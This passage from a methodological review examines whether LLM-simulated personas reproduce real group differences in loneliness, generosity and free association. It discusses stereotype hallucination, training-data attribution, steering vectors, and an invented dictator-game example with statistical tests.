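| DeepSeek V4 Flash, estimated | −0.37 | −0.31 | −0.41 | −0.23 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra reversed the difference in Italy and Poland when it answered as individual people, but its direct estimates were closer to the real difference in every country. Its simulated older Italians averaged 5.98, while its direct estimate for that group was 4.10 and the real average was 4.19. As in Jang and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, the role-played answers did not reflect what the model had learned.

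Mistral's estimates of the age difference were all close to zero, so it seems not to have learned that younger adults are lonelier. If that were the only problem, its simulated age groups should also have differed little, but in three countries its simulated older people were about a point lonelier than its younger ones. Including age in the prompt also made its predictions of the group means less accurate in all four countries.

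Li, Rettinger and Beyer say that these errors fit the stereotype of the lonely old person, but that their experiment cannot show whether the stereotype caused them. Asking the model for a direct estimate shows whether it lacks the information or doesn't use it, but both the accurate estimate and the lonely character could come from the training text. For example, the estimate might draw on survey reports and the character on novels. It might help to also ask the model how lonely most people *believe* the old and the young to be. If the simulated difference were closer to this answer than to the model's estimate of the real difference, a stereotype would be the more likely cause.

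Another weakness of the test is that the models may have seen the results of the 2022 survey in training, so an accurate estimate could be memorized from it. Terra's simulated difference also depended heavily on how the introduction to the questions was worded. In Sweden, it ranged from −1.70 to 0.90 across three wordings. Italy and Poland were the only countries where it had the opposite sign to the real difference under all three.

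DeepSeek's simulated people matched the real differences between the two age groups more closely than its estimates did. However, the simulated people in both groups scored too low on loneliness, by about 0.7 to 0.9 points on average, and these errors partly cancelled out when the groups were compared. DeepSeek's estimates of each group's mean were more accurate than the means of its simulated people.

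### Pictures with no settled meaning

Plenty of text exists about loneliness and age, so a model may repeat an answer from its training data. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using four Rorschach inkblots and eight abstract artworks. They asked 300 people to name three objects, three concepts and a feeling that each picture brought to mind. For each of five pairs of groups, such as women and men or Republicans and Democrats, another 300 participants predicted what members of both groups would say.

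GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B each interpreted the pictures under personas such as "You are a Republican" and also predicted the groups' answers without a persona. To measure how different the groups' answers were, Zhao and colleagues gave each set of seven words to a language model and asked which of the two groups it came from. The table shows how often the guess was right, first with GPT-4o mini as the judge and then with Llama; random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

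| | Women or men, own answers | Women or men, predicted | Party, own answers | Party, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54 / 49 | 75 / 64 | 49 / 46 | 65 / 57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51 / 51 | 85 / 71 | 51 / 54 | 90 / 84 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 60 / 56 | 90 / 80 | 64 / 58 | 79 / 72 |

The judges found practically no difference between real women's and men's own answers, or between those of GPT-4o mini's female and male personas. Clear differences appeared only in the predictions. Zhao and colleagues argue that people exaggerate real but weak tendencies, while the models produce differences that match neither people's answers nor the models' own. They call the models' behaviour *stereotype hallucination*.

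For gender, people and models differ less sharply than these terms suggest. People's own answers hardly differed by gender, so people had little to exaggerate and must also have invented much of what they predicted. GPT-4o mini's predictions for women and men were easier to tell apart than people's by only 7 to 10 percentage points, the smallest margin of the five pairs of groups. The case for a difference in kind therefore depends more on what the predictions said. People's predictions stayed fairly close in meaning to their own answers, while GPT-4o mini's moved much further from its own.

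The task also encouraged both people and models to predict differences. The prediction instructions falsely stated that research had found significant differences between the two groups, and they asked about both groups together. People and models got the same instructions, so the comparison between them is fair, but the size of the predicted differences is weak evidence of what a model would do if it hadn't been told to expect any.

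Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that stereotype hallucination persisted even after they fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on participants' answers. According to their methods section, they instead put a participant's answers to three pictures into GPT-4o mini's prompt and had it predict that person's answers to a fourth. The predicted answers varied more than the personas' answers but less than people's. Like people's answers, they hardly differed between groups. Zhao and colleagues used this method only for individual answers, not for the group predictions in which the stereotypes had appeared. The experiment therefore shows that examples from one person do not restore the full variety of human answers, but it does not test whether fine-tuning would remove invented group differences.

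The differences could still come from learned associations. Llama, which a different company trained, identified the group in GPT-4o mini's predictions 71% of the time for gender and 84% for party. It could not have done that if the words had been chosen at random, so the two models must share many associations with these groups, most likely because they learned from similar text. A great deal of text connects women with certain objects and feelings, even though none describes what women see in a particular inkblot. By the definitions used here, most of these differences look like learned social bias filling a gap in the model's information. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that models "default to socially available prototypes when uncertainty is high".

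The personas' own answers matter more for simulated agents than the predictions do. GPT-4o mini's female and male personas gave indistinguishable answers about pictures unrelated to gender. If the same personas differed on a lottery question, something in that question would probably be linked to gender in the model.

### Invented groups

Unfamiliar pictures prevent a model from repeating a memorised answer, but the word "women" still carries its associations. An invented group has no such associations. Social psychologists have used arbitrary groups since Henri Tajfel's work around 1970, which found that people favour their own group even when the division is meaningless. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a paper in which Messi Lee reports a human-like bias of this kind.

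To test an ethnic difference in risk-taking, a researcher could tell some agents that they belong to an invented people, the Tarvans, and others that they belong to another, the Melori. These names work like placebo attributes, but they can also replace a real ethnicity without changing the rest of the sentence. The test needs many pairs of names, because any one name may resemble that of a real people or place. If agents from different invented peoples differ as much as Black and white agents do, the model may be reacting to group labels in general, and a stereotype isn't needed to explain the ethnic difference. A much larger difference between the real groups would suggest that the model has associations with those groups in particular.

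Invented groups are less useful for testing how agents treat others, because the model may have learned from human writing that people tend to favour their own side. A simulated Tarvan might then give more money to Tarvans than to Melori because of the training data, even though the data contains nothing about either group.

### Comparing a model before and after tuning

Some developers publish both the base model and the tuned one, so researchers can run the same paired prompts on each. If the base model shows the effect, tuning did not introduce it. An effect that appears only in the tuned model is harder to interpret, because the base model may have had the same association but used the persona too little to show it.

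Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for 57 attributes in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attributes included age, gender and country, but not ethnicity. The models chose between two answers to questions about opinions, decisions and social judgements, and the researchers measured each attribute's effect in log odds. They then estimated how much tuning had multiplied each effect, so an effect that rose from 0.4 to 0.6 would have a multiplier of 1.5.

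The first stage of tuning trained OLMo-3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, on examples of good answers. It increased the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but reduced the effect of gender in all three question types. Tuning therefore did more than make the model more decisive, which would have multiplied every effect by the same number, as lowering the temperature does.

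Something in this stage must have affected gender differently from most other attributes. Training that favours equal treatment is an obvious candidate, since Wang and colleagues found text advocating it in OLMo-3's tuning data. Or the tuned model may have learned to rely on details that are more informative about the question, such as a person's stated tolerance for risk, which would have reduced gender's influence without anyone intending it. Zhou and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

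The results also depend on how the prompt is worded. When the wording changed, multipliers estimated from the old wordings predicted the tuned model's effects less accurately than newly estimated ones in all six pairs tested. In three pairs, including OLMo-3, the old multipliers were also less accurate than a single multiplier for all attributes. The study of OLMo-3 therefore does not establish that tuning reduces gender effects in every kind of prompt.

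The effects also became much smaller when the attribute appeared in a detailed profile. In the base models, the same statement about a personality trait then had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had as the only fact about the person. So a researcher who traces the effect of a one-line persona to a training stage may have explained something that hardly occurs in simulations with full profiles.

In a separate comparison with American surveys, the tuned models got the direction of group differences right 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time. The base models did about equally well (54% to 70%), and tuning made a significant difference in only one pair. Most of the errors in direction therefore don't seem to come from tuning. They may come from wrong associations in the base models or from their weak response to personas.

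Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed OLMo-3 through four stages: the base model, tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and training on tasks that a program can check. They had each version write stories about people in 15 occupations. When the prompt didn't give the person's gender, the odds that the model wrote about a woman rose at each later stage, to 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those of the base model. If the base model wrote about women half the time, the last version would do so 76% of the time.

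Later training raised the share of women in the models' writing but did not remove the stereotypes about occupations. For all but the most male-dominated occupations, the models wrote about women more often than women's share of the American workforce would suggest. Yet they were still far more likely to write about a woman when the person was a secretary than when the person was a carpenter. Counting how many women a model writes about would therefore miss this difference.

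Gadhia and colleagues also had the base model continue a first-person description, but instructed the later versions to write a story of up to 300 words. Some of the jump from 1 to 2.31 may come from this difference in prompts. The later versions all received the same prompt, and between them the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. It is therefore fairly certain that the tuned versions write about more women under their usual prompt, but much less certain that each training stage contributed.

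When the prompt did state the gender, tuning affected stories about women and men differently. Stories about men were more varied than the base model's after every stage of tuning, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women were only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after the first stage, and not significantly more varied after the later ones. A tuned model may therefore portray simulated women with less variety than simulated men, even if its base model did not.

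### Searching the training text

OLMo-3's developer also published the model's training text, so Gadhia and colleagues could search it for the source of the shift towards women. They counted gendered words in the 2.1 million examples used in the first stage of tuning. Words for women and girls occurred 7.7% more often than words for men and boys, making up about 52% of the gendered words. However, mentions of the 15 occupations referred mostly to men. They conclude that neither count explains the shift, and the occupation count would predict a shift towards men.

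The shift could still come from the training data. An essay arguing that women belong in every profession could influence the model far more than a thousand routine uses of "she", yet barely change a word count. The count also left out data from the later stages of training, where comparing answers in pairs could teach the model to favour stories about women even if few of the stories were about women.

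Counts from the training data have explained more in other cases. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a huge collection of captioned images and counted how often each gender appeared with particular concepts. A simple linear formula based on these counts predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in the image models CLIP and Stable Diffusion. For language models, *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared associations between gender and occupation in the training text of an earlier OLMo with those in the model's output. According to a summary by Gadhia and colleagues, the base model amplified the biases in the text, and tuning reduced them somewhat but left the stereotypes in place.

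A more specific approach is to look for the documents behind a single answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that finds exact matches for an OLMo model's text in its full training data within seconds. This could help trace an agent's explanation if the model had copied a phrase, but it cannot trace the choice itself, since the word "accept" occurs in millions of documents.

*Influence functions* can find relevant documents without matching words. They estimate how the probability of an answer would change if the developer retrained the model without a given document. Retraining once for every document is impossible, so researchers approximate the result with

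$$I(z,a)=\nabla L(a)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where $z$ is a training document and $a$ is the answer to be explained. $L$ is the model's loss, which is high for text that the model considers improbable. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how the loss changes when the model's parameters change slightly, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. A document gets a high score if learning from it changes the parameters in a way that also makes the answer more probable.

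*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such methods find the right documents. The researchers trained one small model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with all sentences that had a certain property removed, such as a particular grammatical construction or a fact. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences must have taught it. The researchers then checked whether the influence scores pointed to these sentences. High-scoring documents were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with the method and the task.

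Sindlinger and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential ones in only 30% to 55% of cases. A document can score highly because it shares some other feature with the answer. Suppose a simulated widow turns down a lottery, and the method gives a high score to a story about a widow who refuses to gamble. The reason may be that the story mentions a widow, that it mentions gambling, or just that its style is similar.

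A researcher can avoid part of this problem by explaining the difference between two answers rather than a single answer. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each document's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on a nearly identical correct one. With paired prompts, a researcher could similarly compare a document's influence on "accept" for Ms. Huang and for Mr. Huang. The influence of documents that affect both answers equally, such as explanations of the ultimatum game, would then cancel out.

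A researcher who reports that a stereotype came from particular training documents should confirm it with at least one different kind of attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one approach may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

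Failing to find a sentence that states the difference is even weaker evidence, because the difference may still be a learned bias rather than a hallucination. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed every phrase built like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text. The model still learned the construction by generalising from related phrases. Similarly, a model could learn that old men avoid lotteries without reading that anywhere, from text about old people being careful and careful people not gambling.

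### Changing the text and training again

The most convincing test is to change the training text and see whether the effect changes. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with OLMo 2, whose developer had saved copies of the model at many points during its initial training. They started from one of these copies, edited the documents that came next in training, and repeated that part of the training.

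Nadkarni and colleagues measured gender bias with sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", asking the model which person the pronoun referred to. The model often did better when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the occupation. They selected sentences that showed this bias and swapped the gender of the stereotypical pronouns in training documents that mentioned the occupations. The bias fell in both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model, for occupations stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female.

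They also repeated the training several times with and without the edits, because even identical data gave slightly different models each time. Without the repetitions, this random variation could look like an effect of the edited documents. A stereotype measured in one trained model may also partly reflect random variation, since another training run on the same text might have produced a somewhat different bias.

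Editing the text provides causal evidence, but it does not show that the edited documents were the only cause. Nadkarni and colleagues ran a similar experiment on facts such as the capital of France. When they removed the documents that mentioned both terms in a fact, such as Paris and France, the model learned the facts less well, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if it had always given the most common answer. The model stopped learning the facts completely only when they removed every document that mentioned either term. Models may also learn stereotypes partly from documents other than the obvious ones.

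To test whether a gender difference in lottery choices comes from the training data, a researcher could swap the pronouns in documents about gambling and investment. If simulated women became less cautious relative to simulated men, those documents would be at least part of the cause. If nothing changed, the association might come from text on other subjects, such as stories about mothers who worry about their children. The early copies that Nadkarni and colleagues used may be too weak to play an economic game, in which case the researcher would have to continue training them for much longer.

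The main obstacle is the cost of such tests. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes studying the problem in very small models trained on little text. Their training text is meant to resemble what a child encounters, but it contains more toxic and hateful sentences than that of BERT, an older and larger language model. The study concludes that the small models can acquire and lose biases in much the same way as BERT. But neither kind of model can play a person in an economic game, so the results would show how bias develops in general, not where a particular agent's choice came from.

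### Looking inside the model

A model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers, called the model's *internal state*. Researchers can record this state for many prompts about women and many about men, then subtract the average for men from the average for women to get a *steering vector*. Adding this vector to the internal state while the model processes a new prompt should make it respond more as if the prompt described a woman, and subtracting it should do the reverse.

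Ma (2025), in *Steering Prosocial AI Agents*, extracted such vectors from a model playing the dictator game, including one that leads from "male" to "female". Manipulating them substantially changed how the agent's attributes related to its choices. This shows that the model represents the attribute internally and that this representation affects how much the agent gives.

A vector does not show where a representation came from, because any consistent difference between two sets of prompts can produce a vector, even the difference between odd and even house numbers. But a vector can show which other ideas a gender effect involves. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derived an altruism vector from the dictator game and applied it to other games. In the trust game, where an investor decides how much money to hand to a partner, adding the vector raised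 the average investment from 16.4% of the investor's money to 43.2%. Subtracting it lowered the investment to 2.8%, so the vector represents something broader than how to answer one question.

A researcher could combine the two methods. Let $g$ be the vector from "male" to "female" and $a$ the altruism vector from the same model. Their similarity is

$$\cos(g,a)=\frac{g\cdot a}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert}$$

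which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A clearly positive value would mean that describing the agent as a woman also makes it more altruistic internally. The researcher could then remove from $g$ the part that it shares with $a$ and run the game again. If the gender difference in giving disappeared, the effect would depend on an association between women and altruism. A preference for the letter A would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Vectors for irrelevant details such as house numbers would show how much similarity arises by chance.

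Such vectors can change a model's answers more than persona prompts do. Palmer (2025) found that they reliably moved models towards keeping more money in games like the dictator game, while persona prompts had a more limited effect. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) compares persona prompts with internal methods in lottery and ultimatum games. But a strong vector can also push a model into states that no normal prompt would produce, so a researcher trying to explain an ordinary attribute effect should use a change about as large as the one the persona causes.

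The vectors are also less precise than their names suggest. A "gender" vector may include class, age or occupation if the prompts used to create it differed in these respects, just as a first name can signal more than gender. Anthis and colleagues cite studies in which steering vectors had limited use and harmful side effects, particularly when researchers tried to remove bias, and others in which the vectors worked poorly on unfamiliar prompts.

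### What closed models allow

All methods that use more than a model's answers require access that most developers of commercial models do not give. Retraining requires the training text and saved copies of the model, and searching for source documents requires at least the text. Steering vectors require the model's parameters, which are public for models such as Llama and Qwen even though their training text is not. A company that offers a model only through an online service usually withholds the text, the saved copies and the parameters. In the loneliness study, the online services also did not show which dated version of a model was answering.

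*GPT and Prejudice* (2025) says that progress in tracing biases to their sources has been slow partly because the training text of commercial models is inaccessible. The study trains a model on a small historical collection and looks for the collection's social themes in the model's internal state. This works because the researchers know what is in the training text.

With a closed model, the researcher can still vary the wording, ask for direct estimates, and use unfamiliar material or invented groups. Suppose simulated women avoid risk in several unrelated tasks, the difference grows when a lottery is called an investment, and invented groups show no similar effect. A learned association would then be the best explanation, because an accidental reaction to the prompt would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But the researcher could not say whether the association came from the original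 training text or from tuning, or which documents it came from.

Training can affect persona effects differently in different models, so findings from an open model may not apply to a commercial one. Zhou and colleagues calculated a multiplier for how tuning changed each attribute's effect in one pair of models, then tested whether those multipliers could predict the changes in another pair, adjusting only for overall strength. In 40 of 42 combinations, they predicted the changes less accurately than a single multiplier for all attributes. All of these models were small and open, and some were closely related. Evidence that tuning weakened gender effects in OLMo-3 is therefore a reason to test a commercial model for the same change rather than assume it.

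## Worked example: judging three simulated group differences

Suppose a researcher has agents play the dictator game with $100 to divide. She wants to know whether the amount they give away depends on their gender, ethnicity or age. The study and its results are invented.

She writes paired prompts for women and men, for Black and white people, and for people aged 70 and 30. Each pair comes in ten wordings, and she collects 50 answers for each persona and wording. Answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of $15, so within one wording the gap between two groups has a sampling error of

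$$15\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{50}}=3$$

dollars. Even if the wording made no difference, the ten gaps would have a standard deviation of about $3.

Some real models vary much less than this. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o played a $100 dictator game 100 times and gave away exactly $50 every time.

The table shows the invented results in dollars. A positive gap means that the group named first gives more.

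| | Women minus men | Black minus white | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the ten wordings, sorted | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 13 | −8, −7, −4, −2, −1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 10 | −11, −9, −8, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, −1 |
| Mean gap | 6 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Standard deviation across wordings | 4 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Standard error of the mean gap | 1.26 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| 95% interval | 3.1 to 8.9 | −3.8 to 4.8 | −7.5 to −2.5 |

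The standard error is the standard deviation across wordings divided by $\sqrt{10}$. With only ten wordings, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way, instead of the usual 1.96.

Pooling all 500 answers for each persona, and ignoring which wording produced each answer, would give a standard error of 0.95 for all three attributes. For ethnicity, that is half the correct figure. This mistake is Clark's fixed-effect fallacy. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) also found it in brain imaging.

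*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns against the opposite mistake of collecting one answer per prompt and attributing the differences to the prompts. In the invented study, a gap based on one answer from each persona would have a sampling error of $21, far larger than any effect of wording.

### The order of questions

The researcher asks five questions, starting with those that need only the model.

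| Question | "Yes" rules out | "No" rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the interval across wordings exclude zero? | Random variation and the quirks of one phrasing | A stable effect larger than the interval allows |
| 2. Is the gap larger than nearly all placebo gaps? | A reaction to any change in the persona | A claim that the attribute matters more than an irrelevant detail |
| 3. Does the gap match the human gap? | A large error in the gap | An accurate copy of the real difference |
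| 4. Does the model's direct estimate match the human gap? | Missing knowledge as the cause of an error | Role-play as the only cause |
| 5. Does the error follow a stereotype named beforehand? | Very little, since half of all random errors would too | That stereotype as a simple explanation |

For the second question, she tests 20 placebo pairs, such as odd and even house numbers, with the same ten wordings. Only one of the 20 pairs has an average gap larger than $3 in either direction.

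### Gender

The gender gap of $6 passes the first two tests because its interval excludes zero and it is twice as large as nearly all the placebo gaps. The variance across wordings is 16, and sampling accounts for 9 of that, which leaves wording noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{16-9}\approx 2.6$ dollars. That estimate is rough, because ten gaps with no wording noise would still have a standard deviation of $4 or more about 7% of the time. The interval is valid whether or not wording adds noise, since it uses the total variation.

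In the invented human study, women give $2 more than men, which is realistic for the standard dictator game. *Are women more generous than men?* (Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, 2021) combined the original data from 53 papers and found that women gave 2.3 percentage points more when the recipient was an anonymous person.

The simulated gap is therefore $4 wider than the human gap, but the human gap is uncertain too. Real people's gifts have a standard deviation of about $23 out of $100, so with 2,000 women and 2,000 men, the human gap has a standard error of $0.73. The 95% interval for the simulation's error then runs from about $0.90 to $7.10. With only 200 of each, it would run from about −$1 to $9, and the researcher could not say that the simulation exaggerates the gap. Many real studies are too small for this comparison. Among the standard dictator games that Bilén and colleagues collected,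 the median study had a 9% chance of detecting the average gender difference.

When she asks the model directly how much women and men give, its estimates differ by $2, which is the correct gap. The gap triples when the model plays the people. She concludes that the difference is real but that the model exaggerates it in role-play.

Real models also predict effects better than they act them out. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 classic social experiments. The best model scored 0.847 when it predicted the direction of an effect and 0.453 when its agents had to produce the effect through their actions. Part of that gap may come from interaction between agents, which a dictator game doesn't have. But *Bias Cascade* also shows that a model with correct beliefs can still produce the wrong effect. Suppose an experiment raises the share of people who think cooperation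 pays from 25% to 75%, and people cooperate only if they think so. A model with the same beliefs that always cooperates, perhaps because of its assistant training, would show no effect.

The exaggeration could come from a stereotype, because people exaggerate this difference too. In *Gender differences in altruism*, Brañas-Garza, Capraro and Rascón-Ramírez (2016) paid Americans to guess what share of the money a dictator would give. The guesses were 41% for women and 23% for men, while the real figures were 30% and 25%. People were nearly right about men but greatly overestimated women, so they expected a gap of 18 percentage points when the real gap was 5.

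The researcher can look for the same pattern in her group averages. If simulated men give about as much as real men but simulated women give more than real women, the model may have learned what people expect of women rather than what women do. If instead simulated men give less than real men, this stereotype is a poor explanation.

### Ethnicity

The average gap between Black and white agents is only $0.50, and its sign changes from one wording to another. The wording noise is $\sqrt{36-9}\approx 5.2$ dollars, twice as large as for gender. Ethnicity therefore has no stable effect.

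Within one wording, a gap of $5.90 or more is significant at the 5% level. Four of the ten wordings produce a gap that large, with Black agents giving more in two and white agents giving more in the other two. A researcher who had used only one of these four wordings could easily have reported a difference between Black and white agents and given a plausible explanation for it.

Researchers have the same freedom in real studies. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* repeated part of Argyle and colleagues' work on silicon samples with 66 defensible set-ups. How well the method appeared to work depended on the set-up, with the correlation between the patterns in the simulated and human data ranging from 0.23 to 0.84.

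A result of "no stable effect" is still compatible with a real effect, because the interval runs from an average gap of almost $5 in favour of Black agents to one of almost $4 in favour of white agents. To narrow the interval, she needs more wordings rather than more answers to each. Forty wordings with 50 answers each would shrink the margin from $4.30 to about $2 either way.

The changes of sign may also follow a pattern. If the five wordings with positive gaps all used labels and the five with negative gaps all used names, there might be two stable effects that cancel out. She would have to test this on new wordings, because she would have noticed it only after seeing the results.

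### Age

Agents aged 70 give $5 less than agents aged 30, and they give less in all ten wordings. In the invented human study, older people give $8 more than younger people. The model's direct estimate is $7 more. People the researcher asked before the experiment also expected older players to be more generous.

The simulated gap therefore contradicts the human data, the model's own estimate and the stereotype. It is too stable to be random variation, and the model has the information, so the gap is a reproducible error of unknown source.

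It would be tempting to call this a hallucination, because nothing seems to support it. But she has ruled out only one stereotype, and at least three other causes are possible:

- *Inferred poverty.* The model may assume that a 70-year-old lives on a small pension and has little to give. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Older Adults More Prosocial Than Younger Adults?*, reviewed 46 studies and found that older people were significantly more prosocial only where they also had a higher social and economic status than the younger group. Stating the same income and savings in both prompts would test this explanation.
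- *Assistant training.* Tuning may have weakened an association between age and generosity so much that it reversed. If a base version of the model is available, the researcher can check whether its older agents give more.
- *Leaking numbers.* If the prompt asks how many dollars the agent keeps, the "70" in "70-year-old" may pull the answer towards 70, and the "30" towards 30. Older agents would then keep more for a reason that has nothing to do with old people. Replacing the ages with "retired" and "just out of college" would remove the numbers, although it would also add information about work and education.

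The error would be a learned social bias if it came from either of the first two causes, but it would have no social source if it came from the third. The size and stability of the gap are the same in all three cases.

Even a reversed gap that does fit a stereotype may stay unexplained, as in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*.

### When a test is missing

The next table gives the three verdicts and shows what the researcher would have concluded without one of the tests.

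| | All tests | Only one wording | No human data | No direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Real difference, exaggerated in role-play | Anything from no gap to $13 | Stable gap, possibly accurate | Real difference, exaggerated for an unknown reason |
| Ethnicity | No stable effect | A significant gap in four wordings out of ten | No stable effect, but real groups may differ | No stable effect |
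| Age | Reproducible error of unknown source | A gap of $1 to $11 | Stable gap, possibly accurate | Reproducible error, possibly from missing knowledge |

Human data make the most difference for gender and age. Without them, the researcher might accept both gaps as findings about people, although one is three times too wide and the other has the wrong sign. Leaving out the placebos would matter less here, but if house numbers had regularly produced gaps of $6, she could not have said that gender mattered more than an irrelevant detail.

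The gender verdict is provisional because it depends on which human study the researcher uses. Bilén and colleagues estimate that the true gap varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, most would lie between about −4 and 9 points, a range that includes the simulated $6. *Gender differences in dictator giving* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports that among 1,161 people tested at a Spanish university, women gave 35% of the money and men 25%. Compared with that 10-point gap, a simulated gap of $6 would be too small. The researcher should therefore decide whom the agents represent before she looks at their answers, and choose the human study to match.

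The human benchmark for age is also open to dispute. The review *Aging and wisdom* describes an analysis of 129 dictator-game experiments in which giving rose strongly with age, but two of three later studies found no significant relationship. If the real gap were zero, the simulated −$5 would still be an error, though a smaller one. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* also found that some conclusions depended on the choice of human sample. The age gap in France was 1.00 point in one sample and 0.52 in another, and switching samples reversed whether role-play or direct estimation came closer to the human gap for two of the three models.

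All three verdicts also depend on the answer format, which is the same in all ten wordings. When Wang, Yao and their coauthors replaced free answers with a list of 21 amounts, the average decision changed significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and decision. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) found, with three small models, that the format can also affect measures of gender bias. In one of its examples, a boy is afraid of failing math and a girl asks for a harder class. When asked who is bad at math, Gemma chose "Undetermined" from a list but answered "The boy" when it could reply freely.

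The design of the persona may matter more than its wording. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, switching between four agent designs changed the scores more than paraphrasing one design did, in all four combinations of model and study. The researcher should therefore repeat the paired prompts with a second answer format and a second kind of persona before relying on any of her verdicts. The age gap is the best place to start, because a change in its sign could also help identify the cause.

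## Correcting group differences in simulated agents

The easiest correction is to average over more prompts. In the invented dictator game, ten wordings gave a gender gap of $6 with a standard error of $1.26. A hundred wordings would cut the standard error to about $0.40, but the gap would stay near $6, although real women give only $2 more than men. Averaging removes arbitrary variation between phrasings and runs, but not a learned association, which affects every wording.

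Telling the model not to stereotype takes just as little effort. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried several prompts that encouraged neutrality when simulating American voters and survey respondents. Performance hardly differed between them. The remaining remedies all need information about real people.

### Richer personas

Adding invented details to personas to make agents more individual can make simulations less accurate. Li and colleagues had language models expand profiles that followed census data on age, sex, race and state. The bare census profiles produced election results closest to the real ones, and the results moved further away as the models added more. With free-form biographies from Llama 3.1 70B, every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 election. When a model invents a woman's life, it can write stereotypes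 of women into the persona, and the agent then acts on them, as in the flood scenario of *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*.

Adding a real person's survey answers to an agent's prompt can bring simulated answers closer to real ones. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) used a European survey of people over 50 to build two agents for each respondent. One agent's prompt contained seven facts, including age, gender and income. The other's also contained about 175 of the respondent's survey answers. Both agents ran on Qwen 3 14B, a small open model. They were tested on 15 questions whose answers were left out of the prompts. For the agents with only seven facts, 42% of answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 28% for the agents that also had survey answers.

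The demographic agents' answers clustered around the average. When the model estimated their chances of working full-time after 63, it mostly gave middling values, while real people tended to give very low or very high ones. These agents were also unrealistically accurate. Nearly all of them correctly calculated that €2,000 at 10% interest grows to €2,420 in two years. The agents with survey answers made somewhat more mistakes, such as leaving out compound interest, but were still far more accurate than people.

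The extra answers also reduced the influence of age and gender. In another test, with agents modelled on Americans, age and gender group explained about 10% of the variation in risk tolerance among demographic agents and 2% among agents with survey answers. Garzón and colleagues had no individual human answers to these questions, so 2% might be too low. Only the agents with survey answers showed significant interactions between risk tolerance, financial knowledge and attitude to the future, as people had in an earlier study, and Garzón and colleagues also count this as a success. But one of these interactions had the opposite sign in people, and another was absent.

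The choice of facts in a persona also matters. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave six open models five facts about each respondent in four American and German surveys. The best method was to pick the five facts that correlated most strongly with the answer in the real data, but this requires real answers to the same question or a similar one. Facts picked by a language model worked less well. Personas worked best on questions that divided people. However, Fröhling and colleagues compared only whole populations, and a correct total can hide a reversed gap between groups.

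Personas built from interviews are the most expensive kind. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They have since updated the paper with Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each kind of agent matched its human counterpart's answers to General Social Survey questions, and the difference in accuracy between the political groups that the agents predicted best and worst.

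| | Demographics | Interview | Survey answers | Interview and survey | Same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60.4 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| Gap between political groups (points) | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so demographics added almost nothing. When agents were given both interviews and survey answers, the accuracy gap between political groups was no larger than the gap in how consistently people in those groups repeated their own answers. Accuracy for women and men differed by at most 0.8 points with every kind of persona.

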